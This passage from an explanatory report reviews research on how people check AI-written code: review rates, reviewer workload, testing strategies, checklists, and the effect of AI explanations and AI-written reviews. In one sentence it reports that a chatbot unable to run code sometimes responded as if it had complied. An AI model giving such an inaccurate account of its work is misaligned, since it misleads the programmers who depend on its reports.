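Other data suggest that human oversight of agents' changes has increased. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, analysed public projects on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. In mid-2025, more than half of the agent-written changes that teams merged had received no human review. By early 2026, that share had fallen to about 14 percent, similar to the share for human-written changes.

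In Agarwal and colleagues' data, the developer who asked the agent for the change was the only person to examine 40.1 percent of agent-written changes. The corresponding figure for human-written changes was 21.5 percent. Agent-written changes get independent review more often than human-written ones if that developer counts as a reviewer, but less often if the developer counts as the author.

AI tools that review code complicate the picture further. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, found that 61 percent of agent-written pull requests in their full sample had no review at all. That sounds alarming, but projects differ greatly in how much they review anything. The table covers only projects with both agent-written and human-written pull requests, and its percentages follow from the paper's counts:

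| Who reviewed the pull request | Agent-written (9,616) | Human-written (5,574) |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 28.9% | 34.5% |
| AI tools only | 41.0% | 34.7% |
| People and AI tools | 24.4% | 14.3% |
| People only | 5.7% | 16.5% |
| At least one person | 30.1% | 30.8% |

People reviewed about three in ten pull requests, whether an agent or a person wrote them. The main difference was that people who reviewed agents' changes usually did so alongside an AI tool.

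When people took part in a review, they left an average of 2.2 comments on agent-written pull requests and 2.6 on human-written ones. But about a quarter of their comments on the agent-written pull requests were instructions to an AI tool. Without those and similar commands to automated systems, the averages fall to 1.4 and 2.4.

Even this gap may overstate the difference in care. Duma and colleagues classified comments by their wording, so a comment telling an agent to fix the result for repeated numbers would count as an instruction, even though the reviewer had found a real fault. Among the remaining comments, they put "thanks" in the same category as a detailed criticism.

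Studies also disagree about whether agents' changes get more discussion. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) reports that agents' changes received more comments on average than people's, even though teams merged them faster. Agarwal and colleagues also found that agents' changes were merged faster, but with less discussion. According to *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), Zhong and colleagues examined 278,790 review conversations and found that people went through 11.8 percent more rounds of review with AI-generated code. More rounds could mean reviewers were more demanding or the code needed more repairs, so the count can't show how carefully they reviewed it.

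### Twice as many changes for each reviewer

AI can also affect review by producing more code to check. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers at a software company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer asked engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged.

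The company reached its target after ten months. The average active developer submitted 44.3 pull requests in April 2026, up from 21.2 a month in early 2025, and the company labelled about 90 percent of them as AI-authored. He and his colleagues attribute roughly a 1.5-fold increase to developers' own use of AI. The rest of the increase occurred across all developers at the same time, and how much of it came from AI can't be determined from the data.

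Because the company also had more developers by then, the total number of pull requests grew by a factor of 3.1. The number of people reviewing them grew by a factor of only 1.5, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share with a written comment from a reviewer fell from about 39 to 21 percent. The share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19 to 84 percent.

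Percentages alone hide part of what happened. For every 100 pull requests that the company handled before the target, the approximate numbers are:

| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| A person reviewed it and wrote a comment | 39 | 65 |
| A person approved it without a comment | 50 | 146 |
| No person reviewed it | 11 | 99 |

People commented on about two-thirds more pull requests than before, so the company was doing more detailed human review in total. But the number of pull requests that got no human review grew ninefold. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. It seems that reviewers had a fairly fixed amount of time for detailed review and that most of the extra changes got none.

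An approval without a comment doesn't prove that the reviewer failed to read the code, since good code may need no comment. It also doesn't suggest attribute substitution in particular, since a reviewer with twice as many changes to approve may knowingly accept the risk of a quick look.

The AI label doesn't seem to have been the reason for the thinner reviews. After adjusting for size, He and colleagues compared AI-labelled pull requests with others that the same developers submitted in the same month. The AI-labelled ones were just as likely to get a human review after the target was set, and they received about 9 percent more human comments. They also took about 20 percent longer to go from the first human review to a decision. The company chose which changes to label, so the labelled ones may have been more complicated in ways the researchers couldn't measure. Even so, the comparison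 suggests that reviewers paid at least as much attention to AI-written changes as to others, and that the volume of work left less attention for all of them.

### Why a low revert rate doesn't rule out missed errors

At the company that He and colleagues studied, reverts, which undo merged changes, became slightly less common as a share of all pull requests. They should have become more common if thinner reviews had let through many more serious faults. In the two weeks after an AI-labelled change, its author was also no more likely to submit a bug fix in the same project than to submit a new feature.

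He and colleagues reasonably take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. It's much weaker evidence that reviewers caught as many faults as before, because a fault leads to a revert only if somebody notices it and decides to undo the change. The faulty number-comparing function returns "no" for certain lists with repeated numbers but doesn't crash, so nobody may notice the fault for months. When somebody does, the obvious remedy is to correct the last line, especially if other code already depends on the function. Programmers also revert sound changes, for example when another team isn't ready for them.

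The revert rate could stay the same while more errors get through review. Suppose 4 percent of merged changes contain a serious fault, and programmers notice and revert half of the faulty ones, so the revert rate is 2 percent. Review then gets worse, and 6 percent of merged changes contain a serious fault. If programmers notice and revert only a third of these because fewer people know the code well, the revert rate is still 2 percent, even though 50 percent more faults have reached users.

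Rapid growth can push the figure down too. A revert usually undoes a change from an earlier month, when there were fewer changes. If the number of pull requests grows by 10 percent a month and programmers always revert 2 percent of changes two months after merging them, reverts will equal about 1.7 percent of the current month's changes (2 ÷ 1.1²). At the company, reverts per developer rose an estimated 1.4 times, while pull requests per developer rose 1.8 times.

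An audit would give a better answer. Experienced programmers could re-examine a random sample of approved changes from before and after the increase, without knowing which period each came from, and count the serious faults. To work out the false acceptance rate, they would also need to know how many faulty changes reviewers had stopped.

### What practitioners find hard about reviewing AI-written code

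Programmers have written a lot about their experience with AI-written changes. Agarwal and colleagues collected 38,709 articles and online discussions about code review and used AI models to label the themes in a random sample of 3,100. The researchers then worked by hand from those labels to identify causes and effects that practitioners believe in.

A common complaint is that AI-written code looks too good. One writer says that "polish can lower the reviewer's guard", and others describe experienced programmers who approve code because it looks professional. This is the clearest description of attribute substitution in the practitioners' accounts, and it fits the argument that polish is weak evidence of quality when faulty code is as polished as sound code. But some practitioners read every line suspiciously because they know that AI wrote it. Agarwal and colleagues propose that such scepticism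 can offset the effect of polish.

Practitioners also complain that they have to reconstruct what the code was meant to do. A reviewer can ask a colleague why a line is there, but a colleague who submits AI-written code may not know. This makes the target question harder, because nobody can judge whether code is correct without knowing what it should do. For instance, the last line of the number-comparing function would be correct if the programmer meant to ignore repeated values, but a reviewer can't tell that from the code alone.

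The third complaint is about volume, and it matches what He and colleagues measured. One writer argued that engineers who review 200 AI-written pull requests in a single sprint, typically a couple of weeks, are "skimming, not reading". Others report that hours of reviewing AI-written code leave them more tired than writing code would. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that a heavier load harms review by leaving less time for each change and by making people less willing to do the job well.

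These accounts can suggest explanations, but the 3,100 documents are not independent observations of the same problem. People with strong views are more likely to post them, some writers work for companies that sell AI tools, and AI may have written some of the documents. Agarwal and colleagues present their theory as a set of proposals for others to test.

*Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners about how they review AI-written and human-written pull requests. Most said they initially trusted the AI-written ones less, yet respondents reported largely the same range of checks for both, and similar technical reasons for stopping a review. Many of Khojah and colleagues' participants also distrusted AI but reviewed supposedly AI-written code in their usual way. A reviewer who never thinks to try repeated numbers will miss the fault in the number-comparing function, however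 much they distrust its author.

When deciding how far to trust an AI-written change, respondents gave more weight to its size and to the expertise of the person who prompted the AI than to the usual information about authors. That expertise is good evidence if the person has checked the code, but much weaker evidence if they have passed it on unread. The experiment at Microsoft suggests that reviewers may give credit for seniority whether or not the person has checked the code.

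## Which review practices make people check correctness itself?

Reviewers can check correctness more directly by deciding what the code should do, including on unusual inputs, and then looking for an input on which it does something else. This gives them a way to find faults, which distrusting AI-written code does not. A test on the right input exposes a fault even when the code looks tidy. Researchers have also tried checklists, different reading orders, smaller changes and forced pauses, but the benefits were mostly small or mixed. The code-review experiments used human-written code.

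### Deciding what the code should do before reading it

A reviewer who starts by reading the code can easily end up asking whether it seems reasonable instead of whether it is correct. Real Python, a website of programming tutorials, advises people who review AI-written code to work out what it is meant to do first. An AI agent can misunderstand a request and write flawless code for the wrong task.

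For the number-comparing function, the reviewer might write: "Return yes if two entries in different positions differ by less than the threshold. Otherwise return no." Writing this down settles whether two equal entries count as close, which the original request left vague. A reviewer who isn't sure can ask the person who wanted the function, before the code can influence the answer.

The next step is to list boundary inputs, where the right answer is about to change or where the function has almost nothing to work with. The reviewer fills in the expected results before running anything:

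| Numbers | Threshold | Reason to try it | Expected | Tidy function's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.5 | The list is empty | no | no |
| 1.0 | 0.5 | There is no pair to compare | no | no |
| 1.0, 1.5 | 0.5 | The difference equals the threshold | no | no |
| 3.0, 1.0, 2.8 | 0.3 | The close pair is not side by side | yes | yes |
| 1.0, 1.0 | 0 | No difference can be below zero | no | no |
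| 1.0, 1.0 | 0.5 | A number appears twice | yes | **no** |

The function passes five of the six tests. On the last one, someone who sees the function's "no" before working out the right answer may think of a reason to accept it.

If every listed input gives the expected result, the reviewer can still search the code for a counterexample, for instance by asking what each condition excludes and whether it should exclude all of that. Asking this about `if a != b` soon turns up the list [1.0, 1.0], because the condition excludes two separate entries with the same number. In Kaufman and Murali's think-aloud study, developers rarely searched this way when an assertion seemed correct.

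The procedure works on this example, but that doesn't prove that it helps reviewers find more faults in general, since they may not think of the input that matters. For *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026), researchers planted one bug in each of five Python functions, wrote scenarios of correct behaviour that could be run as tests, and had AI models review the functions. In one case, all five reviews by a model criticised an assumption about sorting, missed the real fault in the calculation method and concluded that the code was correct. A written scenario can expose a fault like that, which is hard to see in the code. But the researchers wrote each scenario to catch a bug they already knew about, and a real reviewer doesn't have that knowledge.

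### Why a few simple tests mislead

Suppose a fault affects a share *q* of all inputs, and a reviewer tests *n* inputs chosen at random. The chance that every test misses the fault is:

(1 − *q*)ⁿ

With a fault that affects 1 percent of inputs, three tests all miss it 0.99³ = 97 percent of the time. To have a 95 percent chance of catching it, the reviewer needs enough tests to bring 0.99ⁿ down to 0.05:

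*n* = ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1, so 299 tests

| Inputs that the fault affects | Chance that three random tests miss it | Random tests needed for a 95% chance of catching it |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 72.9% | 29 |
| 1% | 97.0% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 99.7% | 2,995 |

The middle row roughly matches the case of the number-comparing function, because about 1 percent of the random five-number lists described earlier contain a repeated number.

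But people rarely choose test inputs at random. They tend to pick ordinary ones, like the raters in Wen and colleagues' experiment who tried two or three simple tests per program. A reviewer who tries only lists without repeated numbers will miss the fault even after a thousand tests, but a single test with [1.0, 1.0] will reveal it.

Passing many random tests also gives only limited assurance. If a function passes 299 of them without a failure, a reviewer can be fairly confident that it fails on less than 1 percent of inputs like the ones tested. It may still fail on rarer inputs, or on kinds of input that the random selection never produces.

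### Testing a rule on many inputs

A computer can run 299 tests in a moment, but somebody has to know the right answer to each. Property testing avoids this problem by checking a rule that must hold for every input of a certain kind. For the number-comparing function, one such rule is that a list with a repeated number must give "yes" whenever the threshold is above zero:

```python
import random

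for _ in range(1000):
    numbers = [random.uniform(0, 100) for _ in range(5)]
    numbers.append(random.choice(numbers))
    assert has_close_elements(numbers, 0.5)
```

On each pass, the program makes a list of five random numbers, adds a copy of one of them, and stops with an error unless the function returns "yes". The tidy function fails on about 90 percent of these lists. On the rest, two different numbers are within 0.5 of each other, so it returns "yes" anyway.

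The choice of rule matters as much as the choice of input does in an ordinary test. These three rules are also true of a correct function:

- Changing the order of the list never changes the answer.
- Adding a number never turns a "yes" into a "no".
- Raising the threshold never turns a "yes" into a "no".

The tidy function obeys all three rules, so a million random tests of them would not reveal its fault. The reviewer still has to think to test repeated numbers, or think of a rule that involves them.

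A simple rule is sometimes enough to catch a fault. In an example from Real Python, a function is meant to average each run of *w* neighbouring numbers in a list. For [1, 2, 3, 4] and *w* = 2, it should return [1.5, 2.5, 3.5], but it stops too early and returns [1.5, 2.5]. Both averages are correct, so the result looks fine to someone who runs the code without first deciding what to expect. A list of *n* numbers has *n* − *w* + 1 runs of length *w*, so a test that counts the results would catch the fault on every list long enough to contain a run.

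### Checklists and reading the tests first

A checklist could remind a reviewer to test inputs with repeated numbers. *A Roadmap on Modern Code Review* (2024), a survey of research, reports that checklists help with complex reviews but may make people do worse on simpler ones. It concludes that no review strategy is best in every situation.

An experiment with 70 Java developers at an outsourcing company in India shows that the benefits can be modest. Each developer reviewed one small change with three faults and two large changes with nine and ten faults. Some had no help, some had an 18-item checklist, and others had a guided version of the checklist. In the guided version, developers went through the same items one class and method at a time (classes and methods are units of Java code) and had to tick each item before moving on.

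All the groups found few of the faults. On average, developers found 12.5 percent of those in the small change, and 7.5 and 2.4 percent of those in the two large ones. In the large change with the lowest average, developers using the ordinary checklist found more faults per minute than developers without help. The guided checklist seemed to help with the small change, but this effect disappeared when the researchers accounted for mental effort, stress and other factors. The guided checklist also made the experiment about half an hour longer.

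Most of the developers had little experience of code review, and many struggled to answer questions about what the code did. A checklist is little help to someone who doesn't understand the code. The researchers had also made sure that at least one checklist item related to each planted fault, whereas a team has to write its checklist without knowing which faults will occur.

Reviewers could also read the tests that come with a change before the change itself, since tests show what the author expects the code to do. *Test-Driven Code Review* (Spadini, Palomba and colleagues, 2019) compared this with reading the code first. In the experiment, 92 developers did 154 reviews of changes to a computer game. The researchers had planted bugs, including a wrong boundary check, and problems that would make the code harder to maintain.

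Reading the tests first did not change the share of bugs that developers found in the game's own code. They found more bugs in the tests but fewer maintenance problems in the game's code, so the reading order seems to have shifted their attention without increasing it.

Reading an author's tests is different from writing down expected behaviour first, so this result isn't evidence against the latter. The author's tests may leave out the same inputs that the author forgot when writing the code. If an AI tool wrote both the code and the tests, one misunderstanding can produce a faulty function and tests that the function passes.

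Automatic testing may also change what reviewers discuss. The entry *When testing meets code review* in FORRT's database of repeated studies describes a 2026 replication by Sun and colleagues. After projects adopted GitHub Actions, which can run tests automatically, reviewers of test code spent less of their discussion on finding faults. They may have had fewer faults to discuss, or taken a successful run as a sign that the tests were good.

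### Which file comes first

Most review tools list changed files in alphabetical order. Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022), in *First Come First Served*, tested whether a file's place in the list affects the chance that reviewers find a bug in it. They asked 106 people, most of them software developers, to review a change to five short Java files. They didn't tell the participants that the first and last files each contained a bug, and they swapped those two files for about half of them.

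One bug was a boundary error. Customers at membership levels 2 to 4 should get a 10 percent discount, but the code checked for levels above 2, so customers at level 2 got no discount. The other was a missing "break" instruction, which made the program apply two shipping surcharges to UK orders.

| Bug | Found when its file came first | Found when its file came last |
|---|---|---|
| Discount for level 2 | 61% (34 of 56) | 36% (18 of 50) |
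| Shipping to the UK | 52% (26 of 50) | 43% (24 of 56) |

Chance is unlikely to explain the difference for the discount bug (p = .011). It could easily explain the difference for the shipping bug (p = .346), though the experiment was too small to rule out a modest effect. Participants had the first file on screen for 8.6 minutes on average and the last for 6.1. About three-quarters of them thought a bug's position had not affected whether they found it.

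Putting the riskiest file first is an easy way to use this finding, but the file that moves to the end will probably get less attention. A test would catch the discount bug more dependably. Testing levels 1, 2, 4 and 5, which lie on either side of each boundary, exposes the error wherever the file appears, but testing only levels 3 and 6 misses it.

Data from real projects suggest the same, but less clearly. Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026), in *Does Order Matter?*, analysed 330,343 pull requests from 182 GitHub projects. They counted a file as having a hidden bug if a later bug-fixing change involved it. By this measure, 56.7 percent of files listed first had a hidden bug, compared with 61.5 percent of those listed thirtieth. Only very large pull requests have a thirtieth file, so the comparison partly reflects differences between large and small changes.

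### How large should a change be?

Rahman and colleagues also found that each extra file in a pull request lowered a given file's odds of receiving a comment by about 8.7 percent. If that rate holds throughout, going from five files to fifteen cuts the odds by about 60 percent (0.913¹⁰ ≈ 0.40). But files with more comments were no less likely to need a bug fix later, so a team that judges reviewers by how much they comment may be rewarding activity that prevents few bugs.

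Smaller changes are likely to be easier to review. Some faults show only when a reader compares separate parts of the code, and people can hold only so much in mind at once. According to Fregnan and colleagues, *Associating working memory capacity and code change ordering with code review performance* (Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli, 2019) found that people with greater working memory capacity were better at detecting such faults. The same study found that reviewers did significantly better on small changes.

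Splitting a change in two may not help. In *The effects of change decomposition on code review* (2018), Di Biase and colleagues asked 28 developers and students to review about 100 lines of changes to a game. The changes added behaviour for one of the player's enemies and reorganised some existing code. Half reviewed everything in one pull request, and the others reviewed the two parts separately.

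Each group had 14 people, who could each find three planted faults, for a total of 42. The group with one pull request found 20 and the group with two found 17, a difference that could easily be chance. The clearer benefit of splitting was fewer false alarms, one instead of six (p = .03). Reviews took about the same time in both groups. The change was only a hundred lines long, so splitting a change of several thousand lines might help more.

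The data from GitHub only partly support the advice to keep changes small. Rahman and colleagues found that files were least likely to need later fixes when the pull request contained around ten files, and more likely to need them when it was very small or very large. They suggest that very small changes may give reviewers too little context. Another possibility is that programmers often make very small changes to files that already cause trouble.

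Real Python says most people can concentrate for about 400 lines of code or an hour of work. A team could start with that limit, but AI agents can write more than that in minutes, and the experiments above don't show how many lines it takes before review stops being effective. Nobody seems to have repeated the experiments on checklists, reading order and splitting with AI-written code either. AI-written changes are often larger, which might strengthen the effects of order and size.

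### Making people think before they accept

A cognitive forcing function is a step that makes people think before they can accept a suggestion. The idea comes from fields such as medicine, where a doctor might have to name an alternative diagnosis before settling on the first. An AI tool could delay its answer or ask people to justify their decision.

In 2021, Zana Buçinca and colleagues found that people were less likely to follow an AI system's wrong suggestions with such forcing steps than with ordinary interfaces that show a suggestion and explain it. But people tended to dislike the most effective versions because they found them frustrating or complicated. A team that lets reviewers choose their own tools may therefore end up with the least effective ones.

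Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tried forcing steps on longer AI output. They gave 214 people five writing tasks, such as analysing product reviews and tidying up the minutes of a meeting. For each task, an AI model supplied a plan and a draft based on it. Three of the five plans contained a deliberate error, which carried over into the draft. After a first look, participants went through one of four procedures before giving their final verdict:

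- **Assumptions.** They chose a step in the plan and identified what the AI had assumed.
- **What if.** They chose the most important step and considered what would happen if it changed or failed.
- **Both.** They answered the assumptions question and then the what-if question.
- **Neither.** They clicked a button to continue.

People who answered the assumptions question accepted faulty work least often, and those who answered the what-if question accepted it most often. No other difference in these rates was significant, so none of the questions did significantly better than the plain button.

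A second analysis, which adjusted for differences between people and tasks, is hard to interpret. In its results, people who saw the assumptions question had 55 percent lower odds of giving accurate feedback than people who saw the plain button, although their unadjusted accuracy was the highest of any group. People were also more accurate on the tasks with errors, although their unadjusted accuracy was lower on those tasks. Both reversals would make sense if the analysis had accidentally modelled the odds of inaccurate feedback instead of accurate feedback, in which case the results would favour the assumptions question. As it stands, the experiment is weak evidence that any of these questions helps.

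The questions didn't noticeably increase participants' reported overall workload. Participants rated the two questions together as more helpful than either alone, even though the combination didn't significantly reduce acceptance of faulty work. In separate interviews with 12 people, one complained that the what-if question "interrupted my thought process", while others said it made them think more deeply.

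The poor result for the what-if question doesn't necessarily count against searching for counterexamples, because participants could answer it by imagining a change to the plan, without comparing the draft with its source. A question for code review could be more specific. For instance, before approving the number-comparing function, a reviewer might have to enter an input on which it could fail, predict the result and run the function. Reviewers could still end up typing [1.0, 2.0] every time, so a team would need to check whether the inputs ever reveal any errors.

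### Rewards, feedback and extra care for risky changes

Shaw and Nave's participants resisted wrong advice more often when they received money and immediate feedback, so motivation probably matters in code review too. But it is hard to decide what to reward at work. Paying reviewers a bonus for every objection would encourage needless ones, and paying them for speed would encourage quick approvals. A fair reward would depend on whether the reviewer was right, which usually takes a long time to find out.

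Teams can get faster feedback by planting known faults in some of the changes that people review and removing them before anyone uses the code. Reviewers would then soon learn what they had missed. The results would be more precise for a team than for one person. If a reviewer catches 12 of 20 planted faults, the false acceptance rate is 40 percent, but the reviewer's long-run rate could plausibly be anywhere from 19 to 64 percent. Planted faults may also be easier or harder to spot than those AI tools actually make.

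Teams can also save their closest attention for changes where a mistake would do the most harm. A rough estimate of what closer review is worth is:

chance of a serious fault × chance that closer review catches it × cost of the fault

Suppose a change to a login system has a 2 percent chance of a serious fault that would take 1,000 hours to fix. If closer review catches half of such faults, it saves an average of 0.02 × 0.5 × 1,000 = 10 hours. If a change to an internal report has a 10 percent chance of a fault that would take four hours to fix, the same review saves an average of only 0.2 hours. If the review takes an hour, it's worth doing for the login system but not for the report, even though the change to the report is five times as likely to have a fault.

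The estimate depends on how people will use the code, which may not be obvious from the code itself. The number-comparing function looks harmless, but if a railway used it to warn of trains too close together on a track, it could fail to warn about two trains recorded at exactly the same point.

JetBrains' *Our Framework for Reviewing AI-Generated Code* (2026) proposes that reviewers put more effort into the riskier parts of a change, and that review tools mark which parts are risky or uncertain. JetBrains, which makes programming tools, points out that every line a language model writes appears equally confident, and that reviewers can't judge the model as they would a colleague whose strengths they know. The proposal comes from design work with 17 practitioners and a survey of 43 software professionals, which can show what reviewers want from a tool but not whether they would find more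 faults with it. Marking risky code could also make people neglect the rest, as students in Skitka's experiment missed events that their computerised aid failed to announce.

### Comparing published advice with the evidence

GitHub publishes a guide to reviewing AI-generated code. It cites no studies, but much of its advice overlaps with what researchers have tested:

| Advice | Who gives it | What is known about its effect on finding faults |
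|---|---|---|
| Run automatic tests first | GitHub | Catches faults on the inputs that the tests cover |
| Work out the purpose before reading | Real Python | Sensible, but the experiments above didn't test it |
| Use a checklist | GitHub, Real Python | Small and inconsistent benefits |
| Give risky code more attention | JetBrains, Real Python | Indirect support, since people found one of two bugs more often when its file came first |
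| Involve teammates in sensitive changes | GitHub | Unclear, and partners didn't help in Skitka's flight simulation |
| Prefer readable code with clear comments | GitHub | Helps later maintenance, but doesn't show that code is correct |

Tests are the best-supported practice because their results don't depend on a reviewer's impression of the code. In its guide, GitHub asks reviewers to make sure all tests pass before they consider whether the code solves the right problem. This order saves time on code that plainly doesn't work. But a reviewer who sees every test pass may feel that the main question is settled, so it would be safer to write down the expected results before looking.

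The guide also tells reviewers to watch for deleted tests and to be sceptical of code that "looks right" but doesn't do what they intended. It suggests asking an AI tool which edge cases the code might mishandle.

The advice to prefer readable, well-documented code is about maintainability, not correctness, so a team could have reviewers record separately whether the code is easy to maintain and which inputs they used to check that it works.

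## Do explanations and AI reviewers help people find errors?

A reviewer who can't think of an input that exposes a fault might ask an AI tool to explain the code, or have a second AI system review it. This could make checking easier, because the reviewer gets a specific claim to check instead of a whole program. But the reviewer might also accept the explanation or review as readily as the code, and end up trusting two outputs without checking either. There is evidence for both effects. Explanations help most when people can check them quickly. AI reviewers can catch faults that people miss, but people who start from an AI review tend to concentrate on the places it mentions.

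### When an explanation is easier to check than the answer

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) argues that people weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against what they stand to gain. If checking the explanation takes about as long as solving the problem, many people accept the answer without checking it.

One experiment tested whether explanations help people find an AI's errors, using mazes with four possible exits. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80 percent of the time. Some participants saw only the suggestion, while others also saw the AI's route highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the highlighted route passed through a wall.

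In the first experiment, with 340 people, the highlighted route made no detectable difference on small mazes (10 by 10 squares) or medium ones (25 by 25). On large mazes (50 by 50), people who saw the route accepted fewer wrong exits and were more accurate overall. Solving a large maze takes a lot of work, but following a coloured line until it hits a wall is fairly easy.

The explanation's format mattered as much as its content. In the second experiment, people who had to trace the AI's route from written directions ("left, up, right") accepted more wrong exits than people who saw the route highlighted, and about as many as people who got no explanation. In a third version, the route turned blue after crossing a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw it accepted a wrong exit.

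People also accepted fewer wrong exits when a correct answer earned 50 cents than when it earned 1 cent. If an AI is wrong a fifth of the time, a perfect check is worth an average of 10 cents at the higher reward and 0.2 cents at the lower one. These results look more like people deliberately saving effort than unknowingly substituting one question for another.

For code, most explanations resemble the route in words. An AI-generated explanation of the number-comparing function might read, "The last line stops the function from comparing a number with itself." To check this, a reviewer has to work out which pairs the line removes, which is the original problem. A counterexample is more like the blue line. If the tool provides the counterexample that the function returns "no" for [1.0, 1.0] with a threshold of 0.5, the reviewer can check it in seconds by running the function.

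The mazes were also unusually favourable to explanations, because every wrong answer came with a route that visibly broke the rules. A model that overlooks repeated values when writing code can overlook them again in a fluent explanation of that code. Even accurate explanations don't always help, as Kaufman and Murali found with comments that matched an assertion exactly.

### More agreement or better judgement?

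An explanation can raise accuracy just by making people more willing to accept an AI's answers, provided the AI is usually right. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports enough detail to separate this from better error detection. Participants answered questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools, with help from a model that was right 60 percent of the time:

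| Help from the AI | Accepted its right answers | Corrected its wrong answers | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Answer and expert explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Answer and AI explanation | over 87.5% | under 50% | 72.5% |

The "over 87.5%" follows from the other figures, since:

accuracy = 0.6 × (share of right answers accepted) + 0.4 × (share of wrong answers corrected)

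People who saw AI explanations were more accurate than the model alone and 24 points more accurate than people who saw only its answers. At least 15 of those points came from accepting more of the model's right answers. The explanations also helped people correct more of its wrong answers than any other group did, but they still left more than half uncorrected.

*Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) argues that justifications should be judged by whether they help people tell right answers from wrong ones. It cites several studies in which explanations made people agree with an AI more often, whether or not the AI was right.

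Whether explanations help may depend on access to evidence. In a fact-checking experiment described in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people saw a claim, a model's verdict and its level of certainty, with or without an explanation. Explanations did not make people rely too heavily on the model, and participants often used the evidence to spot persuasive but misleading explanations. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) suggests giving people evidence without a recommended verdict, for example by having the AI set out the case for and against a claim.

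People's preferences are a poor guide to which explanations help them judge accurately. Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues (2026), in *It Matters How You Say It*, asked 98 people to judge 40 claims and let them request a hint in one of eight styles. Hints with step-by-step reasoning were among those with the largest gains in accuracy, but participants preferred hints that placed the claim in a different context. Each style had its own five claims, so the claims may account for some of the differences between styles.

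### When the explanation is the whole check

*User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (O'Brien, Santos Alves and colleagues, 2025) cites two earlier studies in which some programmers checked a model's code only by asking the model to explain it. These programmers answer the easier question of whether the explanation makes sense instead of whether the code is correct. This check is weak because the same misunderstanding can shape both the code and the explanation.

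Users may also misjudge what an explanation is based on. O'Brien and colleagues examined conversations from 2023 and 2024 with a chatbot that could neither run code nor browse the web. They found 450 programming conversations in which the user seemed to expect at least one ability the chatbot lacked. The chatbot explicitly refused in only a minority of these and sometimes responded as if it had complied.

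If a chatbot writes, "I checked this with repeated values and it works," that is a test result if it ran the code and only a prediction if it didn't. Many current tools can run code, so a programmer needs to see the input and the result to know which it is.

### Showing what the code does

Live programming tools display a program's values beside the code as it runs, so people can watch what the code does without relying on a description. For the number-comparing function with a threshold of 0.5, such a display could show the following:

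| List | Pairs formed | Pairs left after the last line | Smallest difference left | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0, 2.0, 4.0 | 9 | 6 | 1.0 | no |
| 1.0, 1.0, 2.0 | 9 | 4 | 1.0 | **no** |

A three-item list has six pairs of separate entries, so the 4 in the second row reveals the fault. But the display shows only what happened, so the reviewer has to know that the number should be 6. Someone who tries only the first list will not see the fault.

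Watching a program run can create false confidence. O'Brien and colleagues describe older research in which people who build spreadsheets were far more likely to accept a wrong value than to reject a right one. Just seeing the spreadsheet produce values made them more confident in it.

A fair test of live programming therefore has to measure more than whether people like it. *Validating AI-Generated Code with Live Programming* (2023) compares whether participants thought they had succeeded with whether their finished code was correct. This comparison shows both when people trusted faulty code and when they doubted correct code.

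Another approach is to highlight uncertain passages by marking the words or symbols to which the language model gave a low probability when writing them. *PaperTrail* (2026) summarises mixed evidence on this. In one laboratory study, highlighting based on confidence helped people catch errors, and in another, signs of uncertainty made people rely less on wrong answers. But in a third, marking individual words often slowed people down and didn't reliably help them decide when to trust the model.

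Highlighting can work only if the model tends to be unsure where it is wrong. The condition `if a != b` appears in many correct programs, so a model may write it with high confidence even where it is a mistake. A reviewer who reads only the highlighted parts would skip that line.

### Starting from an AI-written review

An AI review goes further than highlighting because it states what is supposedly wrong. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) tested how this affects human reviewers. They planted 48 problems in 12 small programs and analysed 72 reviews by 29 developers. Some reviews started from scratch, some from a GPT-4 review, and some from a review that listed every planted problem. The researchers had written this last kind themselves but told participants it was generated automatically.

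| | No AI review | GPT-4 review | Complete review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems reported (average) | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Planted problems found | 50% (median) | 50% (median) | usually 100% |
| Different lines commented on, all reviews together | 484 | 371 | 407 |
| Time taken (average) | 42 minutes | 56 minutes | 57 minutes |
| Confidence out of 5 (average) | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

Developers kept an average of 89 percent of the problems that GPT-4 reported. This made their reviews longer, but they found no more of the planted problems. Two other developers rated the extra problems from GPT-4 as less severe than the planted ones. GPT-4 also missed some serious faults, including a hexadecimal conversion that used base 8 instead of base 16.

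The reviewers seem to have shifted their attention to the places GPT-4 mentioned. Developers working alone commented on many different lines, while those who started from an AI review mostly commented on the lines it had flagged. GPT-4's reviews already contained 42 percent of the planted problems on average, and the developers added few others. This resembles the errors of omission in Skitka's flight simulator. But Tufano and colleagues recorded where people commented, and a person can read a line carefully without commenting on it.

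A rough calculation shows what this narrowing may cost. Suppose a developer finds half of the problems alone, GPT-4 finds 42 percent, and their misses are unrelated. If the developer reviews the code first and reads GPT-4's review afterwards, together they should find:

1 − (0.50 × 0.58) = 71 percent

The real figure would probably be lower, because problems that are hard for a person may also be hard for a model. Still, the estimate suggests that reviewers can lose much of the benefit of an AI review by reading it first. Tufano and colleagues recommend reviewing by hand first, although this wouldn't save time.

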